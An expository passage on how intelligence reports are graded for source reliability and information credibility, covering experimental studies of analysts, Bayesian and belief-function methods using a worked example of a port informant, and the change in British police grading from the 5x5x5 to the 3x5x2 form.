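Samet's averages for single ratings fall most where the wording turns from positive to negative. On the letter scale, this is the step from "fairly reliable" to "not usually reliable", and on the number scale it is the step from "possibly true" to "doubtfully true":

| Step on the letter scale | Fall in probability | Step on the number scale | Fall in probability |
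|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.13 | 1 to 2 | 0.14 |
| B to C | 0.16 | 2 to 3 | 0.18 |
| C to D | 0.21 | 3 to 4 | 0.23 |
| D to E | 0.18 | 4 to 5 | 0.17 |

Wording may not be the only explanation. Under NATO's 2003 definitions, a D source is wrong more often than right, so a reader who knows that definition has good reason to estimate a probability below 0.5. Whatever the explanation, a close choice between C and D needs particular care, because it could change a reader's estimate by about 20 percentage points. The port informant is such a case if he is right about half the time.

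### Secrecy markings and conflicting ratings

Nearly fifty years after Samet's experiment, *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy* (Mandel, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) returned to these questions in two experiments with a total of 57 professional intelligence analysts. The analysts saw joint ratings and estimated how likely the information was to be accurate. They saw nine of the ratings twice, so the researchers could compare each analyst's two answers.

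The researchers also varied the secrecy marking, which had no significant effect on the estimates in either experiment. This is appropriate, because a marking such as "top secret" indicates how much damage disclosure could do, not whether the report is true. The marking could be a weak clue if an agency's best sources produced its most secret reports, but the reliability letter should already reflect the quality of the source.

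Mandel and colleagues also found that analysts gave less stable estimates when the two ratings conflicted. An analyst who saw A1 or E5 twice tended to give similar estimates both times, but estimates for A5 or E1 varied more. Kelly and colleagues point to a possible reason in a 1966 study by Slovic, who found that people used two clues when the clues agreed but only one when they conflicted. An analyst who judges an A5 by its letter the first time and by its number the second will give very different estimates.

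Three of the four authors later questioned their own result in the study with Kelly. They had measured how far an analyst's two answers differed by using an error score that tends to be lower when the answers are near 0 or 100. People usually put A1 near the top of the scale and E5 near the bottom, so the method could make those ratings look more stable than A5 and E1, which tend to get middling answers.

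Kelly and colleagues therefore devised a new rule. It divides the difference between the two answers by the larger answer and, separately, by 100 minus the smaller answer. The error is the larger of the two results, or zero if the answers are identical. For answers of 50 and 55, the results are 5/55 and 5/50, so the error is 0.10.

Two experiments used the rule, one with 74 analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British) and the other with 175 members of the public from Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six joint ratings but no actual report. Everyone saw A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either A3 and C1 or C5 and E3. Using sliders from 0 to 100, they judged how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each rating would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question except the one on trustworthiness twice in the same sitting.

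Among the analysts, the error was lowest for partly matching ratings such as A3, higher for opposite ratings such as A5, and highest for matching ratings such as A1. When the researchers applied the new rule to the 2023 data, the averages came out in the same order:

| Relation between letter and number | Joint ratings | Average error in the 2023 data |
|---|---|---|
| Match | A1, C3, E5 | 0.30 |
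| Differ by two steps | A3, C1, C5, E3 | 0.20 |
| Opposite ends | A5, E1 | 0.23 |

In these older data, only the difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. Among the non-experts, partly matching ratings again had the lowest error, but they differed clearly only from opposite ratings.

These results do not show that conflicting ratings are easier to interpret, because the new rule has the opposite bias. If an analyst gives A1 a 90 and then a 95, the rule divides the five-point difference by 100 − 90, giving an error of 0.50. That is five times the error for a change from 50 to 55. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their rule penalizes extreme answers, though they call the penalty mild.

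A fairer test compares ratings that should all receive middling answers. In the 2023 data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, where the letter and number match, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1. Only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. This gives some support to the original idea that conflict makes readers less consistent, but the sample was small and the result depends on a single comparison. Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest a larger experiment that controls for how extreme the answers are.

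Analysts whose answers varied a lot for one kind of joint rating also tended to vary for the others, with correlations from 0.28 to 0.51. Among the non-experts, only one of the three correlations was clear. The non-experts also took a short test of whether people question an intuitive but wrong answer, but their scores did not predict how consistent they were.

These findings cover only how stable a reader's interpretations are over a few minutes. A reader at headquarters may see two B4 reports a month apart, and their interpretation of the rating could change more over that time.

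### Accurate, trustworthy or useful

In both experiments, a better letter or a better number raised all four kinds of rating. The letter most affected ratings of trustworthiness, and the number most affected ratings of accuracy. The number also had a larger effect when the source was reliable. In Samet's table, by contrast, going from a 1 to a 5 lowers the probability by about 0.6 regardless of the letter.

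Readers who discount a good credibility number because the source is unreliable may be forgetting that the grader, not the source, assigned the number. The 1 in an E1 rating is based on confirming evidence, so the source's bad record is a poor reason to ignore that 1.

The wording of the question also affected which rating influenced the analysts more. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they ranked A5 above E1, A3 above C1, and C5 above E3, each time favoring the better source rating even though the question was about the information. When asked about accuracy, they ranked E1 above A5 and showed no clear preference in the other two pairs. A commander may therefore get a different answer by asking "Can we trust this report?" than by asking "Is it true?"

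Of these judgements, accuracy was the best predictor of how likely people said they were to use the information. It predicted this for A1, A5, E1 and E5 in both experiments. Informativeness improved the prediction for analysts only with E1, but for non-experts with every rating except A1. Trustworthiness also improved the prediction for non-experts with E5.

The analysts and the public gave broadly similar answers, although the two ratings had about half as large an effect among the public. Only 62% of the analysts said they were familiar with the scales. Nobody had a report to read, so analysts could not use their knowledge of a subject to judge a rating such as "C5". The similar answers therefore may not mean that training makes little difference to how people read the codes.

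### Why the number dominated in only one study

Mandel and colleagues expected analysts to give the number more weight than the letter, because the number describes the information directly, while the letter describes only the source. They found no sign of this when analysts judged accuracy. The table compares Samet's averages with the later results from the 74 analysts for pairs of reports in which one has the better letter and the other has the better number.

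| Pair | Samet's mean probabilities | Analysts in 2025, accuracy | Analysts in 2025, trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 and E1 | 0.38 and 0.75 | E1 higher | A5 higher |
| A3 and C1 | 0.74 and 0.87 | No clear difference | A3 higher |
| C5 and E3 | 0.25 and 0.40 | No clear difference | C5 higher |

Sample size is unlikely to explain the contrast. The 2023 experiments were small and might have missed a slight difference, but the captains' preference for the number was large. That preference was also absent among the 175 non-experts, whose accuracy ratings did not differ significantly for any of the three pairs.

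Kelly and colleagues suggest that the captains' task may have affected their answers. Samet asked them about a specific event, an attack on a camp, while the later participants judged the quality of unspecified information. The two questions are logically close, since a report that the enemy will attack tomorrow is accurate only if the attack happens. But a reader who imagines the attack may think harder about what other evidence would show, and so pay more attention to the credibility number.

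A change in the labels could also have contributed. The captains in 1975 saw a 1 labelled "Confirmed by other sources", but participants in 2025 saw NATO's newer label, "Completely credible". Readers can make sense of an unreliable source whose claim others have confirmed, but they may think it a mistake to rate an unreliable source's claim as completely credible. This would help to explain why the captains put E1 so high. However, the new label for 1 would not explain why they also put E3 well above C5.

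Readers may partly be matching the words in the question to the name of a scale. In 1975 the number scale was called "accuracy", which almost matched the question the captains had to answer, how likely a report was to be true. In 2025 it was called "information credibility", and the number lost most of its advantage on questions about accuracy. The letter counted for more when the question used the word "trustworthy", which people often apply to sources.

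No one has directly tested any of these explanations. Researchers could give one group the old names and labels and another group the new ones, then ask half of each group about an attack and half about accuracy in general. Until someone does this, an agency can't assume its readers give the two ratings any particular weight.

### When a source's rating changes

A reader may also have to revise an earlier judgement when the source's rating changes. Suppose the port informant is rated B on Tuesday, and on Wednesday his officer discovers that he invented two earlier reports. His rating drops to D, and anyone who relied on him about the Friday sailing should reconsider their judgement.

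In two experiments, researchers gave intelligence analysts new information about the reliability of sources and measured how far the analysts changed their judgements. The first used a few pieces of intelligence, and each source had one of two reliability values. The second used more sources and a five-point scale. The analysts were less likely to change their judgements significantly when they had a lot of information to deal with, which the researchers thought might be due to mental shortcuts.

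The comparison can't show that the amount of information caused the difference, because the reliability scale also changed. Moving from one of two values to the other is a large change, while moving one step on a five-point scale may justify only a small adjustment. A smaller revision can also be correct when there is more evidence. If the informant's report is one of three about the *Marisol*, his downgrade from B to D matters a great deal, but if it is one of thirty independent reports, the Friday date may still be very likely.

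An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the scale the same and calculating how much each new rating should change the answer. Meanwhile, staff could extend the lineage record to cover finished assessments as well as reports. When the informant's rating drops to D, they could redo the *Marisol* assessment without his report, instead of relying on the analyst to remember how much it had counted.

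## Turning the two ratings into a probability

A reader who has a letter and a number still needs one figure, the probability that the *Marisol* will sail on Friday. As with copied reports, Bayes' rule gives it from two ingredients, the prior probability, which is how likely the sailing was before the report arrived, and the report's likelihood ratio:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

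Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Suppose again that the informant's likelihood ratio is 4, because he says "Friday" 80% of the time when the ship will sail on Friday and 20% of the time when it won't.

If headquarters gave a Friday sailing an even chance, the odds go from 1 to 4 and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.80. If the ship rarely sails on a Friday and the starting probability is 0.05, the odds go from 1/19 to 4/19 and the probability rises only to 0.17. Counting weeks gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 weeks, the ship sails on a Friday in 50, and the informant reports 40 of those sailings. In the other 950 weeks, he wrongly reports a Friday sailing 190 times. He is right in 80% of all weeks, but only 40 of his 230 reports of a Friday sailing, or 17%, are true.

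Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* matches the credibility number to the prior probability and the reliability letter to the likelihood, the chance of getting the report if the claim is true. The reader also needs the chance of getting the report if the claim is false, because an informant who says "Friday" every week has a likelihood of 1 but provides no information.

The Admiralty Code lists the two ratings but never combines them, as Tucker complains. Leaving the combination to the reader has an advantage, though. If a new satellite image makes the grader's credibility number out of date, the reader can replace it and keep the reliability letter.

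Tucker also wrongly argues that the probability of a claim from a single source can never exceed the source's reliability. If a Friday sailing was already 90% likely, the informant's report raises the odds from 9 to 36 and the probability to 0.97, which is above the informant's reliability of 0.80. Tucker assumes that the overall chance of receiving a report is never lower than the chance of receiving it when the claim is true. Here the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which is lower than the 0.80 chance when the claim is true.

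### From a record to a likelihood ratio

A source's file usually shows what share of his reports proved true. To get a likelihood ratio, the grader converts that share to odds and divides them by the odds that the same claims had before the source reported them.

| Probability of the claims before he reported them | Share that proved true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 4 |
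| 0.8 | 80% | 1 |

These three men have the same record and would probably get the same letter, but the third has told headquarters nothing it didn't already know. A report from a man who is right only 40% of the time, which makes him a D under NATO's 2003 definitions, can be stronger evidence than a report from a B. If his claims each had a probability of 0.10 before he reported them, his likelihood ratio is (0.4/0.6)/(0.1/0.9) = 6.

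A low prior counts against a report when the source could easily have made that particular claim by mistake, but an unlikely claim is not always a reason for doubt. Suppose the ship is equally likely to sail on any day of the week, and the informant names the right day 80% of the time, with his mistakes spread evenly over the other six. When the ship will sail on another day, he wrongly says "Friday" only one time in 30, so his likelihood ratio for Friday is 24. His report raises the odds of a Friday sailing from 1/6 to 4, which is a probability of 0.80, the same as his past accuracy.

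This affects Tucker's account of Curveball, the Iraqi fabricator. Tucker says the detail in Curveball's stories should have lowered their probability, since mobile weapons laboratories were far less likely than weapons of some kind. A detailed claim can't be more probable than a vaguer claim it implies. But how much the report should have changed analysts' estimates depends on how likely a fabricator was to invent that story, and one who knows what his listeners fear may often do so.

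The reader also has to decide what prior a credibility rating of 2 stands for. Icard cites a 1973 US Army study by Johnson in which officers' values for "probable" ran from 0.10 to 0.99. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises those two priors to 0.31 and 0.997. Icard treats such results as an objection to numerical methods in general, but they are a stronger objection to verbal ratings, because readers don't have to interpret "0.8" as they do "probable", though two graders may still judge the evidence differently.

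### Counting the source twice

Suppose a grader gives the Friday sailing an even chance on the other evidence, raises that to 0.80 because the informant is good, and writes a 2. The reader takes the 2 to mean 0.80, then multiplies the odds by 4 again for the B. The odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 0.94, although the evidence supports only 0.80.

The error is worse for surprising claims. From a prior of 0.05, using the informant's record once gives a probability of 0.17, and using it twice gives 0.46. A reader who should think the sailing unlikely will think it almost an even bet. If the informant's reports carried no information, his likelihood ratio would be 1 and using it twice would do no harm, so the mistake mostly inflates the probabilities assigned to reports from sources that headquarters trusts.

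The grader can prevent this by stating whether the number already takes the source into account. Otherwise the reader cannot recover the starting point from the final probability. In a cyber-security example from Kantor and colleagues, an organisation receives two warnings of the same threat, both with medium confidence. Together, the warnings should lower the organisation's alarm if both senders first thought the threat was serious and then found it less so, and raise it if both first saw no threat and then found signs of one.

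Two warnings that each report a probability of 0.5 can combine to give very different results, depending on the probability each sender started with. Suppose the evidence behind the warnings is independent. If both senders started at 0.05, each has found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, and the two findings together raise the probability to 0.95. If both started at 0.9, each has found evidence with a ratio of 1/9, and the two findings together lower the probability to 0.1.

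### When a surprising report lowers trust in its source

So far the informant's likelihood ratio has been fixed. In practice, a report that the *Marisol* is about to do something unheard of also makes headquarters question the informant's reliability. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a model in which one report changes both the probability of the claim and the estimate of the source's reliability.

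They assume that a reliable source always reports the truth, and that an unreliable one says yes with probability *a* whatever the facts are. The reader gives probability *r* to the source being reliable and probability *h* to the claim being true. The chance of a "Friday" report is then *r* + (1 − *r*)*a* if the ship will sail on Friday, and (1 − *r*)*a* if she won't.

Take *r* = 0.8, *a* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.05. In 1,000 such cases the reports would fall like this:

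| Type of source | Will she sail on Friday? | Cases | "Friday" reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Reliable | No | 760 | 0 |
| Random | Yes | 10 | 5 |
| Random | No | 190 | 95 |

There are 140 "Friday" reports. The ship sails in 45 of those cases, so the probability of the claim rises from 0.05 to 45/140 = 0.32. The source is reliable in 40 of them, so trust in him falls from 0.80 to 40/140 = 0.29. In symbols:

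probability of the claim = *h*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*] / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

trust in the source = *hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*a*]

Trust falls because a reliable source would say "Friday" in only 5% of such weeks, while a random one would say it in 50%. This multiplies the odds that he is reliable by *h*/*a* = 0.1, taking them from 4 to 0.4. Trust doesn't change when *h* equals *a*, and it rises when *h* is greater. For example, if the claim's prior probability is 0.8, the report raises it to 0.97 and raises trust from 0.8 to 0.86.

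Bovens and Hartmann also cover reports of evidence for the claim rather than the claim itself. Suppose the informant says the ship is taking on fuel, which it does three times in four before sailing and one time in four otherwise. If *h*, *r* and *a* are all 0.5, his report raises the probability that the ship will sail to 0.625. A direct report that it will sail would raise the probability to 0.75.

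The results depend heavily on *a*, the hardest of the three values to estimate. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, follow Bovens and Hartmann in using 0.5 as a default. That suits a yes-or-no question. A man who is making things up has many stories to choose from, and the chance that he will pick a given one may be much lower. With the same prior of 0.05 and the same initial trust of 0.80, a lower *a* gives quite different answers:

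| Chance that a random source makes this claim | Probability of the claim | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The model assumes that an unreliable source answers as if by tossing a coin, which no real informant does. Merdes and colleagues defend this assumption as a minimal picture of a source about whom the reader knows almost nothing. A more serious limit is that the model leaves out systematic liars. It treats an unreliable source's report as uninformative at worst, so the report can never make a claim less likely.

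They compare it with a model by Olsson (2011), which has a different problem. In that model, a source may be anything from perfectly truthful to always wrong. Suppose headquarters thinks there is a 90% chance that the informant is right nine times in ten and a 10% chance that he is wrong nine times in ten, so his expected accuracy is 0.82. He then makes two separate claims, each with a prior probability of 0.05. His expected accuracy falls to 0.58 after the first claim and 0.25 after the second. Headquarters would treat whatever he says next as evidence that the opposite is true, although nobody has checked either claim.

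Merdes and colleagues tested both models in simulations, where the truth is known by design, and concluded that neither solves the basic problem of learning from sources whose reliability is unknown. They also cite experiments by Collins and colleagues suggesting that ordinary people revise their trust and their belief together. Neither the simulations nor the experiments show how well the models would handle an agency's own files. Icard's survey cites work from the 1970s that applied Bayes' rule to the Sino-Soviet border dispute and to the probability of conflict in the Middle East, but estimating the odds of a war is a different task from converting letter and number ratings into a probability.

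Under Bovens and Hartmann's starting assumptions, Bayes' rule requires the reader to revise a source's reliability when his testimony agrees or disagrees with that of others. Tucker calls this revision a logical fallacy, but his worry about planted sources who back each other up is a better argument against assuming that their reports are independent.

### Which version of the independence rule survives

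Bovens and Hartmann assume that, before the report arrives, learning that a source is reliable doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. The port informant meets this condition, since his good record doesn't make the ship any more likely to sail on a Friday. The grader can therefore still follow this version of the rule, choosing the letter from the informant's record before reading the report and the number from all the other evidence. Each rating then contains information that the other lacks, and the reader can combine them without counting any evidence twice.

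It also requires that the number not already take the source into account. If the number means the probability that the report is true after the grader has considered everything, including who sent it, it can't be independent of the source. From a prior of 0.05, that probability rises to 0.32 if trust in the source is 0.8, but stays at 0.05 if the source is certainly random. NATO's 2003 definitions avoid this difficulty because they base the number on how the report compares with other reports and with the target's habits. The 2016 label "Probably true" has no definition under it, so the grader can't tell from it which meaning to use.

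The rule is wrong if it means that the two judgements must stay unrelated after the report arrives, because what an informant says is evidence that an officer should use in assessing him. In the table of 1,000 cases, if the ship does sail on Friday, the chance that the informant is reliable becomes 40/45, or 0.89. If the ship doesn't sail, the chance becomes zero. It would fall less for a real informant, since reliable people make honest mistakes, which the model leaves out.

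However, the grader must not use the lowered trust to grade the report that caused it. Suppose the grader reads the surprising claim, cuts trust in the informant from 0.80 to 0.29, and marks the report with the letter for 0.29. A reader who starts from the same prior of 0.05 and applies the lower letter gets a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and a probability of 0.09 instead of 0.32. The claim's implausibility has counted against it twice, once in the number and once in the letter. This is double counting in the opposite direction, and it would lead readers to dismiss true reports of change.

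The report should therefore carry the letter the informant had before he made it. The new, lower grade goes into his file for use with his next report. Once the patrol boat has watched the quay, the officer should revise the original 0.80 to reflect the known outcome, because the 0.29 already includes a guess about that outcome.

For a few claims, even the first version fails. If the informant reports that the harbour police now control every informant in the port, the truth of the claim would affect his reliability. Merdes and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone testifies about a bias that all people may share. The grader can't judge the source and the claim separately in such cases, and should say so in a remark.

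Few graders will do these calculations, and the captains in Samet's study apparently didn't. On average they assigned a probability of about 0.86 to an A alone, about 0.61 to a 3 alone, and 0.74 to an A3, roughly halfway between the two. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives 0.91 for an A3.

### Belief functions and subjective logic

Bayes' rule needs a prior, and a grader may have no basis for one. Dempster and Shafer's theory of belief functions avoids this problem by allowing part of the evidence's weight to remain uncommitted. Icard explains that the theory assigns probabilities to sets of possible outcomes rather than to single ones.

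The standard way to allow for a source's reliability is discounting. The reader multiplies the weight behind the source's claim by the source's reliability and moves the rest to "don't know". If the informant flatly says "Friday" and his reliability is 0.8, then 0.8 of the weight goes to Friday and 0.2 goes to "don't know", which means Friday or some other day. Belief in Friday is then 0.8, and its plausibility, the total weight that doesn't contradict it, is 1.

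The reader then has to combine the report with the other evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights from the two bodies of evidence, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. If the ship's habits give a weight of 0.05 to Friday and 0.95 to other days, the combinations that support Friday total 0.05 and those that support other days total 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19. The remaining 0.76 is contradictory and is discarded, so belief in Friday is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.19), or about 0.21.

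Bovens and Hartmann's model gives this same answer when *a* is 1, meaning that an unreliable source was certain to say "Friday" anyway. That assumption is harsher than treating an unreliable source as a coin toss, so the answer is 0.21 rather than 0.32. A reader who stops after discounting makes the opposite error by using the informant's reliability of 0.8 as the probability of an unlikely claim. The method also assumes that the two bodies of evidence are independent and that an unreliable source is uninformative rather than deceitful.

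Subjective logic, a related system that Jøsang developed, expresses each opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. A base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim. Suppose the officer's opinion of the informant is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the informant's opinion about Friday is 0.9 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. Under a common discounting rule, the officer's belief in Friday is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the other 0.28 is uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.86. Cutting the base rate to 0.05 lowers the probability only from 0.86 to 0.73, so this rule is unsafe for surprising claims unless the reader also combines the result with an opinion drawn from the other evidence.

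Icard describes an application to intelligence by Pope, Jøsang and McAnally that treats the letter as the collector's opinion of the source and the number as the source's assessment of how likely the information is. But under the NATO scheme the grader, not the source, assigns the number. If the reader discounts the 1 in an E1 report, the intercept that supports the liar's date also drops out of the calculation. The reader should discount only what the liar said, then add the intercept as separate evidence.

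Icard mentions no trial of either method by graders working on real reports.

### Formalising the NATO definitions

Some researchers tried to turn NATO's text into a formula. Laurence Cholvy and Vincent Nimier worked on this for several years, separately and together. *Information evaluation in fusion using information correlation*, by Besombes, Nimier and Cholvy, bases its score on how far one piece of information supports or contradicts another. *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence*, by Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos (2012), presents a version for reports in ordinary language.

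Besombes and colleagues point out that the 2003 definitions can give one report two numbers. If a second source confirms the Friday sailing and an earlier report contradicts it, the report qualifies for both a 1 and a 5. They say the group's earlier models used the number of independent sources, their reliability, and whether the reports conflict. These models combined reports by a weighted sum, like a vote in which reliable sources have more votes. But the reports had to be in a logical language for a computer to work out the conflicts, unlike an officer's notes on a conversation at the docks.

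In the 2012 method, software uses an ontology, a structured vocabulary of concepts, to find reports on similar subjects. A human operator then rates how far each report supports another, from −1 (contradicts) to +1 (confirms). Two reports may not support each other equally. "It rained last night" fully confirms "the road is wet", but a wet road doesn't prove that it rained.

A new report starts with a score equal to its source's reliability, from 0 to 1. To update a report's score, the method multiplies the score of each related report, including its own, by the degree of support, adds these products to the number of reports, and divides by twice that number. Suppose the Friday report has a score of 0.8 and one other report arrives:

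| New report | Source's reliability | Updated score of the Friday report |
|---|---|---|
| Fully confirms Friday | 0.8 | (0.8 + 0.8 + 2)/4 = 0.90 |
| Fully confirms Friday | 0.2 | (0.8 + 0.2 + 2)/4 = 0.75 |
| Fully contradicts Friday | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.8 + 2)/4 = 0.50 |

In the second row, confirmation from a weak source lowers the score because the formula takes an average, although Besombes and colleagues say that a confirming report increases it. Under Bayes' rule, an independent confirming report can't reduce the probability of a claim unless its source is more likely to say "Friday" when the claim is false than when it is true. The starting score is also a problem because it treats the source's reliability as the probability that his next report is true, however strange the report is.

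Besombes and colleagues set out to show that their process complies with NATO's recommendations. But they call NATO's definitions ambiguous, so compliance is weak evidence that true reports will get high scores. *An Extension of STANAG2022 for Information Scoring* presents a different method, which calculates a single score from the two NATO ratings, the source's proficiency and the likelihood of the information. The paper's two worked examples are evaluating a sensor and extracting information.

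### Icard's logic

Icard abandons the attempt to keep the ratings independent. Since experiments suggest that officers give credibility more weight, he makes the number the main rating and uses the letter to adjust it. An A improves the number by three steps, a B by two and a C by one. A D worsens it by one step and an E by two. Scores can't go above 1 or below 5. These are the results for all 36 joint ratings:

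| Source reliability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The table is based on a ranking of possible situations from most to least plausible. Icard's example is an invented message from a source in a hostile country, "My country is building 8 nuclear submarines". The officer knows of two pieces of evidence that may bear on it: a delivery of eight submarine hulls and a decision to buy new reactors. In the situation where only the first is true, the message is rated 2 and its denial 4. If the source is rated D, the message drops to 3 and the denial improves to 3, so the officer can no longer choose between them.

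The logic is easy to apply because it needs no probabilities, but its step sizes have little justification. Icard concedes that they may seem arbitrary but defends them as consistent with how officers read the ratings.

The table does badly by that standard. Among the 25 ratings from A1 to E5, changing the letter from A to E worsens the final score by 3.2 steps on average, while changing the number from 1 to 5 worsens it by only 2.2. The letter therefore has more influence than the number, whereas Icard intended the number to have more, and Samet's captains gave it more. Even a table that perfectly matched officers' habits would only describe how they judge reports, and they may judge them badly.

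Eleven of the 36 ratings end with a score of 1, including A4, a doubtful report from an excellent source. Icard defines a 1 as a report that independent sources have confirmed, but no one has confirmed the A4 report. The logic also treats a report from a D or E source as evidence against the claim. This is right for a habitual liar, but wrong for someone who guesses, whose report should change nothing, and for someone who is right 40% of the time about claims with a prior probability of 0.10, whose report should raise the probability.

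Icard's logic can also count the source twice. He builds on findings that officers mix the two ratings, and if a grader has already let the source influence the number, adjusting it by the letter, as in the step from 0.80 to 0.94, repeats that influence. The logic works best when graders follow the independence rule, which Icard believes they can't do. He has demonstrated the logic only on the submarine example.

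### What becomes of F and 6

The methods differ most when the grader has no information about the source or the claim.

| Method | Source rated F | Report rated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, with Bovens and Hartmann's model | The reader estimates trust from other untested sources | The reader supplies a base rate |
| Belief functions | All the weight goes to "don't know" | The other evidence is all "don't know" |
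| Subjective logic | Complete uncertainty about the source | Complete uncertainty about the claim |
| Besombes and colleagues | No equivalent, so the operator has to choose a reliability | The score is the source's reliability |
| Icard | The number stays as it is | The letter decides the score, except that F6 stays 6 |

The F and 6 entries for belief functions and subjective logic are the natural translations, but under simple discounting they oddly give an E and an F the same effect. A source with no reliability (E) also moves all the weight to "don't know", so its report adds no information, just like a report from a source whose reliability can't be judged (F).

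That is probably too pessimistic for the stranger. If one in three strangers who approached the agency proved reliable and the rest were no better than guessing, Bovens and Hartmann's model with *a* = 0.5 gives his report a likelihood ratio of 2. This would raise the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.67. That modest gain may be enough to justify sending someone to look at the quay.

A 6 is more dangerous, because several of the methods use the source's reputation in place of a credibility judgement. For a B6 report from an informant with a reliability of 0.8, belief functions give a range from 0.8 to 1, Besombes and colleagues start the score at 0.8, and Icard's table gives a 2. None of these results would change if the report were far less plausible. Using a rough base rate is safer. If one in four freighters that reach the port on a Monday leaves that Friday, the informant's likelihood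 ratio of 4 raises the probability for the *Marisol* from 0.25 to 0.57, and the reader can see which part of the answer came from the informant.

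## How British police changed the scheme: from 5x5x5 to 3x5x2

Police officers who receive a tip-off have to judge the source and the information, as military graders do. They must also consider that acting on the report could expose the informant or lead to a court case. British police forms therefore add a handling code, which sets out who may see the report and what they may do with it. The older form, the 5x5x5, had five options each for source, information and handling. The current one, the 3x5x2, has three source grades, five information grades and two handling codes.

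### The 5x5x5 form

Police adopted the 5x5x5 under the National Intelligence Model, a framework for how forces use intelligence. According to UK Crime Analysis' *5x5x5 system* (2010), a blog post, it replaced a "rule of thumb", and guidelines published in 2006 set out the details. The post's author credits the form with making grading more consistent and easier to audit, but offers no figures. HMRC's *The National Intelligence Model (5x5x5)*, guidance from the British tax authority, gives these categories:

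| Source | Meaning | Intelligence | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always reliable | 1 | Known to be true without reservation |
| B | Mostly reliable | 2 | Known personally to the source but not to the officer |
| C | Sometimes reliable | 3 | Not personally known to the source but corroborated |
| D | Unreliable | 4 | Cannot be judged |
| E | Untested source | 5 | Suspected to be false or malicious |

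A third character, also on a five-point scale, showed who could have access to the report.

The source scale listed "untested" below "unreliable", the same misleading layout as NATO's. The intelligence scale had no grade that exactly described an uncorroborated report an informant had heard from a friend. The officer would probably have given it a 4, the same grade as an anonymous note.

### The 3x5x2 form

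The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, sets out the current form in *Completing an intelligence report*. The last column of this table matches the new grades to the old ones based on their wording.

| Part | Grade | Nearest 5x5x5 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1: Reliable | A or B |
| | 2: Untested | E |
| | 3: Not reliable | D |
| Information | A: Known directly to the source | 1 or 2 |
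| | B: Known indirectly to the source but corroborated | 3 |
| | C: Known indirectly to the source | 4 |
| | D: Not known | 4 |
| | E: Suspected to be false | 5 |

The new form fixes both faults. "Untested" now sits between "reliable" and "not reliable", and uncorroborated hearsay has its own grade, C. But the new form has no clear equivalent for the old grade "sometimes reliable". It also drops the old grade 1, "known to be true without reservation", so a constable's report of something he saw and a trusted informant's report of seeing the same thing can both get 1A.

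To grade a source as reliable, an officer must believe that the source is competent and that its past information has generally been reliable. The College of Policing's guidance is best read as reserving a 3 ("not reliable") for sources there is evidence against, and giving a 2 ("untested") when evidence is lacking. The College's definition of "untested" covers people who have never reported before, and its definition of "not reliable" requires reasonable grounds for doubt. However, the College also says that a source who fails either test for "reliable" should be graded "not reliable", which, taken literally, would include everyone reporting for the first time.

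A 2 also applies to a source who has reported before if nobody has substantiated the information. This is close to the broader definition of NATO's F. Less sensibly, a 2 applies to anyone who has not previously given information "to the person receiving it". An informant with ten good tips on file could therefore be graded untested when a new officer takes over, unless that officer relies on the file.

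### When the letters and numbers changed places

In the 5x5x5, as in the Admiralty Code, a letter rates the source and a number rates the information. In the 3x5x2 it is the other way round. A reader who doesn't know which form an officer used can badly misunderstand a rating:

| Rating | Admiralty Code | 5x5x5 | 3x5x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A source with a bad record | An untested source | Information that police suspect is false |
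| 2 | A report that is probably true | Information the source knows personally | An untested source |
| A1 | An excellent source and a confirmed report | An always reliable source and information known to be true | A handling condition that forbids direct action |

The risk will last as long as the old reports remain in use. A policy framework from HMPPS, the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recognises both sets of police codes. The safest practice is to write the name of the form beside the rating, or to spell out the grades.

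The exact date when police switched is unclear. The College of Policing's *Intelligence report* (2015) was first published on 24 August 2015, and the version updated in January 2022 calls 5x5x5 grades "historic". But the page's first publication may not mark the start of the new form, because the page absorbed older guidance on the 5x5x5, according to the College's *Latest changes*. An undated College log lists links to the old form, added to help forces through the transition, and a separate update about the 3x5x2. Pangea Research's *The 5x5x5 system*, a page on an unofficial website, puts the change at around 2016.

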